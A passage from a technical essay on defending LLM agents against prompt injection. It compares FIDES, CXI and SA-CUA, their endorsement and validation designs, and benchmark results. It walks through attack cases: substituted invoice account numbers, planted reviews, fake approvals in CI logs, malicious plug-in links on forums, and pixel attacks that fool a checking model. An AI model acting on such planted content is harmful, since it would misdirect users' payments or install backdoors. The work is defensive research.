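6. The planner asks the quarantined model for the details of the meeting and passes them, unopened, to the calendar tool.

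The answer could also be one of a fixed set of options, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward the email". FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans below fixed sets of options and free text at the top. A policy can take the type into account.

The planner read untrusted data when it opened the variable in step 5, so a policy that requires a fully trusted context would now block the calendar event. Costa and colleagues relax the policy to accept an untrusted Boolean, on the grounds that a Boolean is unlikely to convey a prompt injection. This relaxation is a small endorsement, and its size can be calculated.

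Hold everything else the planner knows fixed, including any random choices it makes. What it does next then depends only on the answer. If there are n possible answers, there are at most n things it can do next, and the most an attacker can achieve is to choose among them. It takes log₂ n bits to specify one of n possibilities, so one answer conveys at most log₂ n bits of the attacker's influence. If the planner asks k questions with n options each, there are at most nᵏ sequences of answers, and the bound is

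log₂(nᵏ) = k log₂ n

This holds even if the planner chooses each question in the light of earlier answers.

An answer that sorts an email into one of eight categories carries at most 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Ten such answers carry at most 30 bits, enough to distinguish about 1.07 billion possibilities (8¹⁰). A German IBAN has 18 digits after its country code and check digits, which allow 10¹⁸ combinations, or about 59.8 bits, so specifying an arbitrary German account takes at least twenty such answers.

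The count must include every outcome the planner can notice. If the quarantined model may also fail to answer, eight categories make nine outcomes, or at most 3.17 bits. If the planner can see how long the answer took, the timing also carries information, but Costa and colleagues leave timing out of their model. The same bound limits how much an answer about a private document can reveal. FIDES's formal guarantee doesn't cover such leaks, because it tracks the data an agent sends but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls.

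Narrow answers work best when the options are themselves trusted values. If the company's ledger lists two accounts for the supplier, the planner can query which of the two the invoice names, or whether it names neither. That answer carries less than 1.6 bits. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox could get the agent to pay the supplier's other account, or not to pay at all, but could not get the money sent to himself.

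### Where the bound stops helping

An attacker who controls only a few bits can still do a lot of damage, because the bound limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, not how harmful they are. One of the sample runs in Costa and colleagues' paper shows how this might happen. The user asks the agent to look up a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and returns "true", the planner reads that answer, and the agent books four nights. Nobody attacked this run, but a planted review that claimed an average of 4.9 might have produced the same booking.

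One defence of narrow answers is that the user had already authorised this outcome. The review could not have made the agent book a different hotel or forward the user's mail. A developer can therefore check whether each branch of the plan would be acceptable if an attacker chose it. Booking a hotel that the user named might pass this test, but "Pay the invoice if it looks genuine" would fail, because an attacker who controls the one-bit answer can trigger the full payment.

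A series of narrow answers can also reveal a whole value. A planner that needs the account number but may ask only narrow questions could ask for one digit at a time. Each answer is one of ten options, and after 18 of them the planner has the whole account number, because it can calculate the check digits. FIDES's labels would not show this. When FIDES combines two values, the result gets the less restrictive of their two types, so even sixty Booleans combined still count as a Boolean.

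The obvious remedy is to limit how much information the planner can take from each source. Costa and colleagues note that the planning loop could easily keep a record of the session and check arbitrary conditions on it. One condition could limit the planner to, say, 6 bits from any one email, enough for two answers with eight options each. The planner also writes the questions, so an attacker can add questions only if earlier answers influence which ones come next. A planner that has collected 18 digits has still not read a sentence that could give it instructions, but those digits are all an attacker needs when the task is a payment.

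A budget large enough for the supplier's account number also lets the attacker's through, and restricting the type doesn't help because both IBANs are well formed. I see no good solution within this approach other than not using it for such values. A narrow answer can help the planner decide whether to act, or choose among values it already trusts, but it should not supply a new value for a sink where a wrong one does harm. Even in the calendar example, the Boolean settles only whether to create an event, while whoever wrote the email still chooses the date and the participants.

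It is also unclear how well narrow answers work in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo runs because they found it unnecessary for most of the tasks. The planner could request a Boolean, but nothing forced the quarantined model to return one. The completion figures for FIDES therefore don't show how many tasks enforced narrow answers would recover, or how often an attacker could exploit them.

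### What Microsoft shipped

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced a version of FIDES for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version is experimental and so far available only for Python.

By default, the framework hides untrusted tool results behind variables. A quarantined model without tools can answer questions about these results, and its answers stay untrusted. A developer can mark a tool to refuse untrusted input, as Microsoft does in its example for a tool that writes files. If a payment tool were marked this way, the agent could read and summarise the supplier's email, but the framework would block any payment to the account number in it.

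This is closer than the research design to the most cautious view. Microsoft's announcement describes summaries and other text from the quarantined model, but doesn't mention the typed answers that a policy could treat more leniently.

A refusal is overridden mainly through human approval, which is off by default. If the developer turns it on, the user sees which tool call was blocked and which label caused the block, and can override the block. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and wants to explain better why the user is being asked. For the invoice, knowing that the payment tool received untrusted data would not help the user decide whether the account number is right.

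Developers can also let untrusted data through accidentally. Microsoft warns in its announcement that the framework treats a tool's output as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Its documentation gives the default as untrusted, so setting the label explicitly is safer. Another setting declares the trust level of everything a tool returns, overriding the usual rule that output inherits the labels of the input. Microsoft intends it for tools that bring in data from outside, not for tools that transform data the agent already has. If a developer declared a summarising tool trusted, its summary of an attacker's email would be trusted too.

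The same setting would let a developer build an endorser, although Microsoft does not describe it that way. A tool could take the account number from the email, look it up in the supplier ledger and return it as trusted only if it found a match. The framework would accept the tool's label without checking the lookup, so the payment's safety would depend on the tool's code and on who can write to the ledger.

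## Validators outside the model that approve a value for one use

A tool that looks up an account number in the supplier ledger is an endorser written in ordinary code. A developer might prefer to give a second language model the whole email and ask it whether the account number is genuine, because a model can consider things that a ledger doesn't record, such as whether the invoice reads like the supplier's earlier ones.

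### Why a model that has read the email cannot endorse the number

The second model's answer would be as untrusted as the email. In the agent loop that Costa and colleagues formalise, the label on a model's response combines the labels on everything the model received:

ℓ(response) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(tool descriptions)

The email is part of the conversation, so a "yes" from this model is untrusted. If a third model checks the second one's reasoning, its answer gets the same label. *The LLMbda Calculus* also applies the rule to code that a model writes. The program runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so its results can't have a better label. An endorsement that waits for the model's "yes" would also break the condition on pc, because untrusted data would decide whether the program reaches the endorse step.

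This seems to rule out ordinary code as well, since the result of a ledger lookup also depends on a number the attacker may have chosen. The difference is that a reviewer can work out in advance which values the code will accept. Let V(v, T) be the validator's verdict on a value v, given trusted facts T such as the ledger. The values that can pass are

A(T) = { v : V(v, T) = accept }

An attacker can pick any member of A(T) but cannot add to it, because he controls neither the code nor the ledger. If the ledger lists two accounts for the supplier, A(T) has two members, and a reviewer can write them down before any email arrives.

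A model's verdict M(v, c, T) also depends on c, the text around the value, and the attacker writes that text. The values he can get past the model are

{ v : M(v, c, T) = accept for some c }

Nobody knows how to calculate this set for a current model, and the attacker's account number may well be in it. The developer could show the model only the number, in a fixed format. That removes c, but also the wording of the invoice, which was the reason for using a model.

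Chinaei's condition that the validator must be outside the model's trust boundary follows from this. The code can accept a value that a model extracted from the email, as long as no model that read the email takes part in checking the value.

### Models as an extra filter

A model can still serve as a second check that can only refuse. In Google's agent for the Chrome browser, a critic model reviews each proposed action and vetoes it if it does not serve the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action instead of the unfiltered web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Google describes the critic as an extra layer of defence.

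A developer can safely give a model a veto over values that a code validator accepts. If the code accepts the set A and the model accepts the set B, only values in A ∩ B get through. The model's mistakes can block legitimate work, but even if an attacker completely fools the model, it cannot raise the label of a value the code refuses. The developer loses this guarantee if she lets the model's approval override the code's refusal, because the accepted set then becomes A ∪ B.

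Attackers who adapt to a detector usually get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for most of the detectors it tested, but *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its own model-based filter held up against automated attacks tuned to it.

An invoice with a substituted account number also contains little for a filter to detect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes searching for a malicious string less useful.

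### Typed releases

Santos-Grueiro proposes Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), an endorser made entirely of code. It approves a value for one field of one kind of tool call and leaves the rest of the source untrusted.

CXI starts by separating trusted state from writable context. Trusted state includes the user's objective, the security policy, the list of available tools and the recorded approvals. Writable context is anything an attacker could have written or influenced, such as web pages, bug reports, logs, tool outputs and the agent's own stored memories. A protected field is any part of a tool call that selects, authorises or changes an external effect, such as the tool's name, a message's recipient or a file's path.

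A typed release is a validated value that may fill one protected field. With W for writable context, X for a protected field and D for a typed release that the policy authorises, the central rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Untrusted text can therefore reach a protected field only as a release made for that field. The endorser creates one as follows:

1. A model reads the writable context and proposes a value, which is still untrusted.
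2. Trusted code puts the value in canonical form, a single standard spelling. For a file path, `src/../src/parser.py` becomes `src/parser.py`.
3. A validator checks the result against a trusted snapshot, which is a fixed record of the state the agent is working on, such as the current contents of a code repository.
4. If the value passes, the code mints a release. The release records the value's type and provenance, the sources it may come from, the field it may fill, and which endorser and validator approved it.

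The model can propose anything in step 1, because only the trusted code can mint a release.

Releases are deliberately limited to a file path, a time interval, a choice from a fixed list or the identifier of a recorded approval. They exclude explanations in ordinary language because no code could check what an explanation might lead to.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three kinds of validator. A syntactic validator checks only form, as the IBAN checksum does. A lookup validator compares the value with trusted records, such as a supplier ledger. The most demanding kind limits what the value can cause, for example by rejecting any change to a file outside a given folder.

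### A file path from a build log

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent needs the path of the file where a test failed. That path is in the log from the continuous-integration (CI) system, which builds and tests the software after every change. But anyone who can add a test to the project can also print text into the log, including a claim that the change is already approved or a recommendation to run a command on the production database.

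The agent proposes a tool call, and CXI's gate, the component that decides whether the call may run, judges each field separately:

| Field | What the agent took from the log | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| File path | `src/parser.py`, with a release for this field | Accept |
| Tool | The suggestion to use the database tool | Reject |
| Approval state | The word "approved" | Reject |
| Text of a comment | The failing line, quoted | Accept as inert text |

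The release for `src/parser.py` allows the path to fill only the file-path field, not to name a package to install or a target for the CI system. To mark a change as approved, the agent needs a release for an approval already recorded in trusted state.

The quoted line in the comment is what CXI calls opaque data, text that the agent may copy but that authorises nothing. It stays untrusted wherever it is copied. If another agent later reads the comment and can act on it, the line counts as writable context again. If the website runs commands typed into comments, the comment field is no longer inert, and the policy must treat it as protected.

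CXI tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. The name `repo.write_file` appears in the trusted list of tools, but if the log persuaded the model to pick that tool, the choice came from writable context and the gate rejects it. For each field f, the runtime keeps a set Π[f] of everything that may have influenced the value. The gate accepts a value v for a protected field only if

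every item in Π[f] may influence f, and
at least one item in Π[f] authorises v

The requirement on every item keeps the log from influencing the choice of tool. The requirement on v stops an agent from using a release for `src/parser.py` to justify `src/secrets.py`. If the runtime cannot determine what influenced a field, the gate rejects the call.

### Keeping the log away from the other fields

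In an ordinary agent, one model reads the log and then writes the whole tool call. The log may have influenced every field, so under these rules the gate would have to reject the call, even if the user had named the tool herself. CXI therefore has to produce the protected fields without letting the log influence them.

For models behind a commercial API, it divides the work much as the dual-LLM pattern does. A reader model receives the log and returns typed facts. The host software then fills each protected field from trusted policy and valid releases, or has a separate writer model do so. The writer receives only trusted state and the releases valid for its field.

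A developer who runs an open-weight model on her own machines has more control. In the strictest version, the model generates each protected field from a fresh prompt that contains only trusted state, the releases valid for that field, and any related fields the gate has already authorised. The software does not reuse any stored computation from an earlier prompt that included the log.

A faster version keeps the log in the prompt but masks it. When a transformer generates a token, it scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. CXI sets the scores of blocked tokens to −∞, so their weights are zero because e^(−∞) = 0.

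Masking only the log's tokens leaves a gap, because the model may have written a summary of the log, and the log can still influence a field through that summary. A stricter mask blocks this generated text too. Santos-Grueiro tested the basic mask on four open-weight models, which generated 768 protected fields each without direct access to the log's tokens. He does not claim that this makes a field fully independent of the log inside the model. With a hosted model, the developer has even less evidence, because she can record what she sent but cannot inspect the provider's system.

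### Authorising what a patch or command will do

A typed release works for a file path because code can compare the path with the files that exist. It doesn't work for a patch, the set of file edits that fixes the bug, because a patch is supposed to depend on the bug report and the log, and there is no trusted list of correct patches. The same is true of many database queries and shell commands.

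For these payloads, CXI authorises the effect instead of the text. An adapter, which is trusted code written for one kind of sink, works out what the sink would do with the payload. A validator decides whether that effect is acceptable. The authorisation then covers that effect under the stated conditions and nothing else:

| Payload | What the authorisation covers |
|---|---|
| Patch | The exact change to the repository from a named starting version, including paths, old and new contents, permissions, links and renamed files |
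| File contents | The path, the bytes, the permissions and the state of the target |
| SQL statement | The parsed statement, its parameters, the database structure, the role it runs under and the writes it may make |
| Shell command | The program and its arguments, the environment and folder it runs in, and the limits on its access to files, the network and other processes |

These conditions matter because identical text can do different things. A SQL statement that fails harmlessly under a read-only role can delete records under an administrator's. A safe-looking patch to `docs/setup.md` may change the build system's configuration if that file is a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. The repository adapter resolves such links before it calculates the effect. It also rejects patches that change files outside the permitted folders, switch off the CI checks, write secrets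 or add code that runs automatically during installation.

CXI applies stricter rules to shell commands and never runs a string that came from writable context. The model may propose one of a limited set of intentions, and trusted code writes the command.

Santos-Grueiro ran 28 fixed test cases for repository changes, and the adapter handled all of them correctly. The results show that the adapter follows its rules, but those rules don't measure whether a patch is good. A patch that stays within the permitted folders could still introduce a security hole into `src/parser.py`. CXI ensures that the sink applies exactly the change the validator approved, and relies on the validator, the project's tests and human reviewers to check the quality of that change.

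### One manifest for the whole action

A call can have valid arguments and still happen at the wrong time. If the agent reads in the log that the last deployment failed and needs a retry, it might deploy the software a second time with exactly the arguments authorised for the first. CXI therefore also requires a capability that authorises the call itself. The capability specifies the sink and the operation, sets an expiry time and limits retries. A ledger records when the agent uses it. Other systems use single-use tokens for the same purpose.

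The gate admits an action in six steps:

1. It puts the proposed call in canonical form and records it in an action manifest.
2. It checks that every protected field has a value from trusted state or from a release made for that field.
3. It checks the effect of each patch, query or command against its authorisation.
4. It checks that a capability allows this call to happen.
5. It spends the capability in the ledger, which issues an execution lease. If two requests try to spend the same capability at once, only one succeeds.
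6. It executes the call through the mediated sink, which accepts only calls with a lease.

A failure at any step stops the action.

The manifest ties these checks together. It identifies the exact action, the user or service on whose authority it runs, the trusted snapshot, the policy version and the adapter version. It also contains digests of the evidence for the fields, the effect and the call. A digest is a short value calculated from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the digest. A nonce, a number used only once, distinguishes the action from an otherwise identical one.

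Without the manifest, an attacker could try to combine genuine approvals from different actions. He might take a path release from one task, a patch authorisation from another and an unspent capability from a third. Each would pass its own check, although nobody had authorised the combination. CXI rules this out by requiring all the evidence to refer to the same manifest m:

Admit(m) ⟹ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

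The same requirement prevents reuse. If someone changes one character of the patch after validation, or applies the patch to a newer version of the repository, the digest no longer matches and the gate blocks the action.

To see whether all the parts are necessary, Santos-Grueiro tested simplified designs with some of them missing:

| Design | Attacks rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Tracks the source of each argument | 12 |
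| Grants capabilities for single fields, but has no ledger | 10 |
| Separates reader from writer and has a ledger, but does not check fields | 8 |
| Full CXI | 20 |

CXI stops every attack, as expected, because the cases cover the failures it was designed to stop. The table is more informative about the partial designs, since each let through at least eight attacks. These designs represent general approaches, and their scores do not measure CaMeL, FIDES or any other published system.

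The manifest protects an action only if nothing changes the action after the gate. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that a gateway approves for `alias:merchant:9`, a nickname for a merchant's account. Another component later replaces the nickname with the attacker's account number instead of the merchant's. If the system issues its permit after this replacement, the permit matches the attacker's account. In the paper's remedy, a trusted directory signs a statement linking the nickname to its account number, and a separate verifier checks that statement before the payment.

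CXI puts the gate at the last point before the effect, where it checks the value the sink will use. That may be difficult in a system with many components from different suppliers, which is the setting Zheng and Yang consider. Their prototype allowed no harmful effects in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best of their incomplete configurations allowed harmful effects in 65.6% of them. They present these results as tests of conformance to their design, not as an estimate of real risk. Both designs must also handle approvals that become outdated before the sink acts, a problem that Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) discusses.

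### How CXI performed

The tests with live models used AgentDojo and a set of coding tasks. Santos-Grueiro measures security by the number of escapes, which are cases where a field value, an effect or a call reaches the sink without the authority the policy requires.

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes across six defence conditions, and 199 ended with the task safely completed. Because these figures combine all six conditions, they do not give a completion rate for CXI. In the conditions that required exact-effect authorisation, the gate issued 204 execution leases, and he observed no escapes.

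The coding tests are easier to interpret. There were 400 episodes in which an agent had to change a repository, again with no observed escapes:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task safely completed | 231 | 57.8% |
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 | 18.3% |
| Output parsed, but the effect was not authorised | 61 | 15.3% |
| Action authorised and executed, but the task failed | 35 | 8.8% |

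The gate let 266 actions through, and 231 of them did what the task required. The gate did not cause all of the other 169 episodes to fail, since a model that writes unreadable output or a wrong patch would often fail without any protection. The 61 episodes without authorisation are the failures most likely to be due to the security check. Santos-Grueiro attributes the 169 failures to parsing, validation and task quality, and does not present the 61 refusals as attacks that the gate stopped.

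In a separate experiment, models had to choose between an authorised action and one that used untrusted text directly. Open-weight models chose the unauthorised action in 196 of 300 cases, and a prompt that explained the policy reduced this to 67. The same prompt reduced hosted models' unauthorised choices from 85 of 400 to none. The gate blocked every unauthorised choice under either prompt. Because the experiment offered each model the unauthorised action, these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would come up with one by itself.

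In 192 test cases, CXI stopped every unauthorised action and admitted every legitimate one. A schema check on the names and types of the fields let every unauthorised action run in the same cases.

The tests recorded zero escapes, but the definition of an escape depends on the policy. If a weak validator approves an attacker's value, the value has the authority that the policy requires, so its arrival at the sink does not count as an escape. The tests therefore support the claim that the gate enforces its policy, but they cannot show that the policy is right.

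### The work left to the policy author

Writing that policy takes a lot of work. For 24 sinks, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and write 141 tests for the validators. His first audit of these policies turned up 18 problems. Some payloads that could change a program's behaviour were missing from the policy, some fields for inert text were too broad, and in some places a natural-language statement could count as an approval. When he repeated the audit, there were nine high-severity and nine medium-severity findings, but none that he counted as a final blocker for the policies he tested. A developer who knows the design less well would probably make more such mistakes and find fewer of them. Santos-Grueiro says that policies written by other people still need review.

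The guarantee also assumes that the host software, the tools and the approval records are trustworthy. Every route to a side effect must pass through the gate, so a forgotten helper function that writes files directly would break the guarantee. CXI does not ensure that a task is done well or that an outside service carries out an action exactly once.

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the validators are complete, meaning that they reject every value they should. In the file path example, if the policy permits any of 1,024 files, an attacker who writes to the log can choose which one the agent uses, which gives him 10 bits of influence. That may be acceptable if the agent only reads the file, but not if it deletes it.

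For the supplier's invoice, a developer would have to create a new type of release that may fill only the payment tool's account field. If its validator only checks the IBAN checksum, the intruder's account number passes and receives a genuine release. The gate then binds that number to a payment of 480 euros, uses the capability once and sends the money to the intruder. Every component worked as designed, and the payment would not count as an escape.

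A validator that checks account numbers against the supplier ledger would reject the intruder's number, but it could not approve a new supplier's number. The coding agent can check a path because the repository already contains a trusted record of which files exist, but there is no such record for a new supplier's account.

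## Checking the value against an expectation the attacker cannot touch

A ledger lookup protects the payment because someone recorded the supplier's account number before the email arrived. Seip and colleagues extend this idea to many other kinds of value in SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Before SA-CUA trusts a value from an untrusted page, it uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be and checks whether the two match, which is a form of robust endorsement.

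### How the check works

SA-CUA's planner sees a screenshot in which the software has blacked out everything its rules don't mark as trusted, while its quarantined model sees the whole screen. To use a value from a blacked-out region, the agent goes through five steps:

1. The planner asks the quarantined model for the value and specifies its type, such as a package name, an email address or a URL. It may not request free text.
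2. The planner receives the value as an opaque variable. It may include the variable in an answer to the user, but not in a consequential action.
3. A component that has not seen the value derives an expectation from trusted sources. The expectation can be a single value, a finite set or a pattern.
4. Ordinary code converts the value to a standard form and compares it with the expectation.
5. If they match, the code marks the value as trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise the value stays untrusted.

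As with the ledger lookup, an attacker can get a value through the check only if the trusted sources already allow it. He can still make the endorsement fail, which may stop the task.

A language model can derive the expectation, because an attacker cannot persuade a model that never reads the attacker's text. The blacked-out regions of the screen must therefore cover everything the attacker could have written. On 160 hand-labelled screen captures, SA-CUA's rules left no untrusted free text visible. They also hid 61.8% or 76.8% of the trusted elements, depending on which model proposed the rules, so the planner often cannot see a button it needs.

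### Why a second opinion is not enough

A simpler check would show a second model only the proposed value and have it decide whether the value looks right. Seip and colleagues reject this because a package could have a name like `this-is-the-right-package-send-your-data-to-...`, which contains text meant to persuade the model. Package names, URLs and file paths have room for such text, unlike account numbers. SA-CUA can instead query a model for the package that does the job, without mentioning the candidate, and use code to compare the answer with the candidate.

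Checks by a second model have also failed in tests. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL's design to computer use. Their system, CaMeL-CUA, uses a quarantined vision model to find buttons and read values. As an extra defence, an independent model compared the vision model's answers with the screenshot and the original instruction. The researchers altered the pixels of an advertising banner so that the vision model gave the wrong location with a plausible explanation, and the independent model accepted the answer. The attack worked even when they set the check to favour security, which caused many false alarms.

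### The endorsement routes

SA-CUA has eleven ways to endorse something, each with its own kind of trusted source. The names are shortened here:

| Route | Source of the expectation | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's instruction | A value that appears there as a complete term |
| Recall | A model's knowledge from training | The value the model names when given only a description |
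| Expected | Trusted information the planner already has | Any value on a short list the planner writes |
| Shape | The value's type and a constraint from the task | Any value of the right form, or one of several options the planner wrote |
| Same site | The sender of an email | A link to the sender's own website |
| Allowlist | The operator's list of approved websites | A hostname on the list |
| Registry | A package index that only trusted maintainers can add to | A name in the index |
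| Listing | An official list on an approved website | A value on the list, such as a release number |
| Cross-check | An approved website | The answer that a model finds there without knowing the candidate |
| Procedure | The task, approved websites and a table of known programs | A command whose effects and arguments all pass |
| Element | The contact book, the task or an endorsed value; for controls, a fixed set | A hidden row by a known author, or a hidden button or input field |

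The planner chooses the route, but only from those the value's type allows. Otherwise a planner could give a value a different type to reach a weaker check. Other rules protect the sources. For a listing, part of the web address must come from the user's task, so that an attacker cannot direct the agent to a list of his choice. For the same reason, the question and search terms for a cross-check must come from trusted context.

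### A package name and a command

In the `termcolor` example, the planner can take the "expected" route and use its own knowledge to list five packages for printing coloured text, which might include `termcolor`, `colorama` and `rich`. If the forum post recommends `termcolor`, the code finds it on the list and endorses it. A malicious package with a similar name would not match, because the name must equal an expected one, not just contain one.

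The planner could also use recall, but if the model recalled `colorama`, the check would reject `termcolor`, even though either package would work. A registry lookup would not help, because anyone can publish a package on PyPI, Python's public index. PyPI also has no keyword search, so the agent cannot cross-check the name there.

Commands are harder to check because they can do several things at once. In one test, a Reddit comment gives the agent a command that stops the printing service and then downloads a code repository called ChatOverflow. The planner declares that its task requires downloading and writing files. SA-CUA splits the command and refuses the first part because stopping a service is not among the declared effects. For the download, a model that is given the task but not the comment searches GitHub for the repository the user described. If it finds the same repository, the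 software writes a new command from the approved parts instead of running the text from the page.

### The supplier's account on file

SA-CUA has no specific type for bank accounts, but a developer could add one and use the "expected" route for the invoice. Suppose the company's ledger lists the supplier's account as DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00. The planner looks up this number because the user's request names the supplier. Separately, the quarantined model reads the account number in the email. The code removes the spaces and compares all 22 characters. A genuine invoice passes, but the intruder's number does not match, so it stays untrusted and the payment stops.

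When the expectation is a single number, the email adds nothing to the payment order, because the agent already had the number and could have paid the account on file without opening the invoice. The comparison is still useful, since a mismatch means the supplier has changed banks or someone has tampered with the invoice, and the company would want to know which before paying.

In the invoice tasks that Seip and colleagues tested, SA-CUA checks the sender instead. The user asks the agent to collect invoices from named vendors and forward them to a colleague in accounts. A trusted file lists the open invoices and the email addresses they should come from. An impostor writes from `acme-suppliers.com` rather than `acme-supplies.com`, but SA-CUA reveals only the inbox row whose address matches the file. This endorses the sender but not the contents of the invoice. If an intruder used the vendor's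 real mailbox to send an invoice with his own account number, the agent could forward it.

### Attacks that replace the value

These tasks belong to RTC-value, the set of 78 substitution attacks. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, describe the weakness that RTC-value targets. Their agent, UCM, also hides untrusted parts of a page, but it lets the planner read typed answers from those parts without checking whether the answers are correct. They acknowledge that an attacker could change "false" to "true", or make the agent pick the wrong item from a list of candidates.

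Forty of the RTC-value tasks ask the agent to install vim-commentary, a plug-in for the text editor Vim, with the help of a Reddit thread. The thread contains the correct address, but the attacker has posted a different one above it, along with fake replies that support the attacker's address. The tasks combine two wordings of the request, four malicious links and five excuses for switching, such as an invented security breach in the original plug-in. Some links send secrets from the user's computer to the attacker during the download, and others install a plug-in with a back door.

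Another 28 tasks take place in Thunderbird, an email program. In some, the user wants to send a confidential sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, but an impostor has sent a message under the same name. In others, the agent has to unsubscribe from newsletters or collect attachments, and one of the links or senders is fake. The last ten tasks use GitLab, a site for software projects, and the attacker tries to get his own account added to a project or an extra package source added to its configuration.

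In every task, a trusted source can provide or confirm the right value. The planner gets Lisa Wong's address from the contact book, and SA-CUA uncovers only the message from that exact address. In one of the Vim tasks, the thread gave the plug-in author's username as `tpepe` instead of `tpope`. That username failed both the recall check and the first cross-check. The planner then requested a cross-check of the name it remembered against GitHub, and the agent downloaded the real plug-in.

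### What the experiments found

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and with an unprotected agent. Apart from RTC-value, they used two adapted sets of attacks. In their version of WASP, the agent can complete the user's task without following or even reading the planted text. In their version of RedTeamCUA (RTC), the planted text claims that the agent must first do something harmful, such as delete a key. They also ran tasks without an attacker from OSWorld, a general benchmark for computer use, and from the ten websites that Nikolić and colleagues built. These are the results in per cent with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner:

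| Tasks | Attack success, unprotected | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, modified (42) | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| RTC, modified (65) | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| RTC-value (78) | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| OSWorld, no attacker (36) | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| UCM websites, no attacker (99) | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

Task completion is averaged over runs, and an attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, again no attack succeeded against either. SA-CUA completed 81.5% of the modified RTC tasks and 69.2% of the RTC-value tasks, compared with 27.7% and 29.5% for CaMeL-CUA.

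The RTC-value average combines very different results. SA-CUA completed 83% of the Reddit tasks with Qwen and all of them with Luna, but only 40% of the GitLab tasks with either model, and 8% of the Thunderbird tasks with Qwen and 36% with Luna. An invoice would arrive by email, and in Thunderbird the agent often ran out of steps in a mostly blacked-out mailbox or could not endorse the values it needed. In successful runs with Luna, SA-CUA's planner also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, even after a discount for repeated text.

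The comparison of 86.2% with 18.5% includes 14 of the 65 RTC tasks in which the user's request was so vague that it left the value entirely to the untrusted page. SA-CUA's classifier returns such requests to the user, and in the tests SA-CUA then automatically received a clearer version. Without those 14 tasks, the published rates work out to 90.8% for SA-CUA and 22.9% for CaMeL-CUA, so the gap hardly changes.

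An unfair set-up doesn't seem to explain CaMeL-CUA's low scores either. In Foerster and colleagues' own tests, it completed 15.0% of 339 OSWorld tasks on the first attempt. Their higher figures cover selected tasks and allow up to five attempts. *Secure-CUA*, by a third group (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that CaMeL-CUA completed 13.17% of 400 web tasks without an attacker, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent.

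### How much of this is due to endorsement

Seip and colleagues also ran SA-CUA without its endorsement routes. In the same experiment they let the planner read typed answers directly and removed the rule against clicking in hidden regions, so the results don't isolate the effect of removing endorsement. They ran each version once with Qwen. Attack success rose from zero to 1.5% on the RTC tasks (about one successful attack) and 3.8% on RTC-value (about three), but stayed at zero on WASP.

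The increase is small, given that these attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against an unprotected agent. The researchers explain that the planner could not see the planted instructions, so an attack could work only through the returned value. A planner that receives only a web address, for example, never reads the fake replies that recommend it. The zero in the main results is therefore weak evidence that endorsement itself works, because hiding the screen had already stopped nearly all the attacks.

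Endorsement probably doesn't explain SA-CUA's lead over CaMeL-CUA on the RTC tasks, because in the same experiment completion rose from 80.0% to 98.5% without endorsement and the other two restrictions. The lead more likely comes from SA-CUA's planner being able to look at the trusted parts of the screen after each step, while CaMeL-CUA's planner has to anticipate everything. On WASP, completion fell from 92.9% to 69.0%, mostly because the agent could no longer use endorsement to uncover comment boxes and voting buttons.

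Secure-CUA restricts where untrusted content can go without checking whether the content is correct. Before each action, its planner writes a short program that specifies what to ask about the untrusted content and where the answers may go. If the user wants to copy a customer review into a product's description field, the review can determine the text but not the field. Choudhary and colleagues call this bounded endorsement. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the 400 web tasks, almost as many as the unprotected agent. Bounded endorsement is enough for a review, where the user wants whatever the customer wrote. For an invoice, it would ensure that the account number goes into the account field of the payment form, but the number could still be the attacker's.

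### Expectations that are wrong or too loose

A model's knowledge may be out of date. This usually does no harm, because a correct new value fails to match and the task stops. A wrong value on the page passes only if the model expects the same value. An attacker could try to create such a match by asking the same model for package names, finding one that it invents, and publishing a malicious package under that name.

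The check establishes that the name is the expected one, but not that the software behind it is still safe. The fake warnings in the Vim tasks claim that the original repository has been compromised, and SA-CUA is right to ignore them. But a true warning would not reach the planner either. Recall would still produce the familiar name, and any page that recommended the original would match it.

Patterns give an attacker more freedom. A shape check can accept any version number if the user leaves the version open, so an attacker could choose an old release with a known security hole. Checking the number against the official release list would exclude invented versions, but not old ones. For account numbers, a shape check would be no better than the IBAN checksum. The same-site check has a similar weakness because an attacker's link matches his own website. The agent therefore has to verify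 the sender first.

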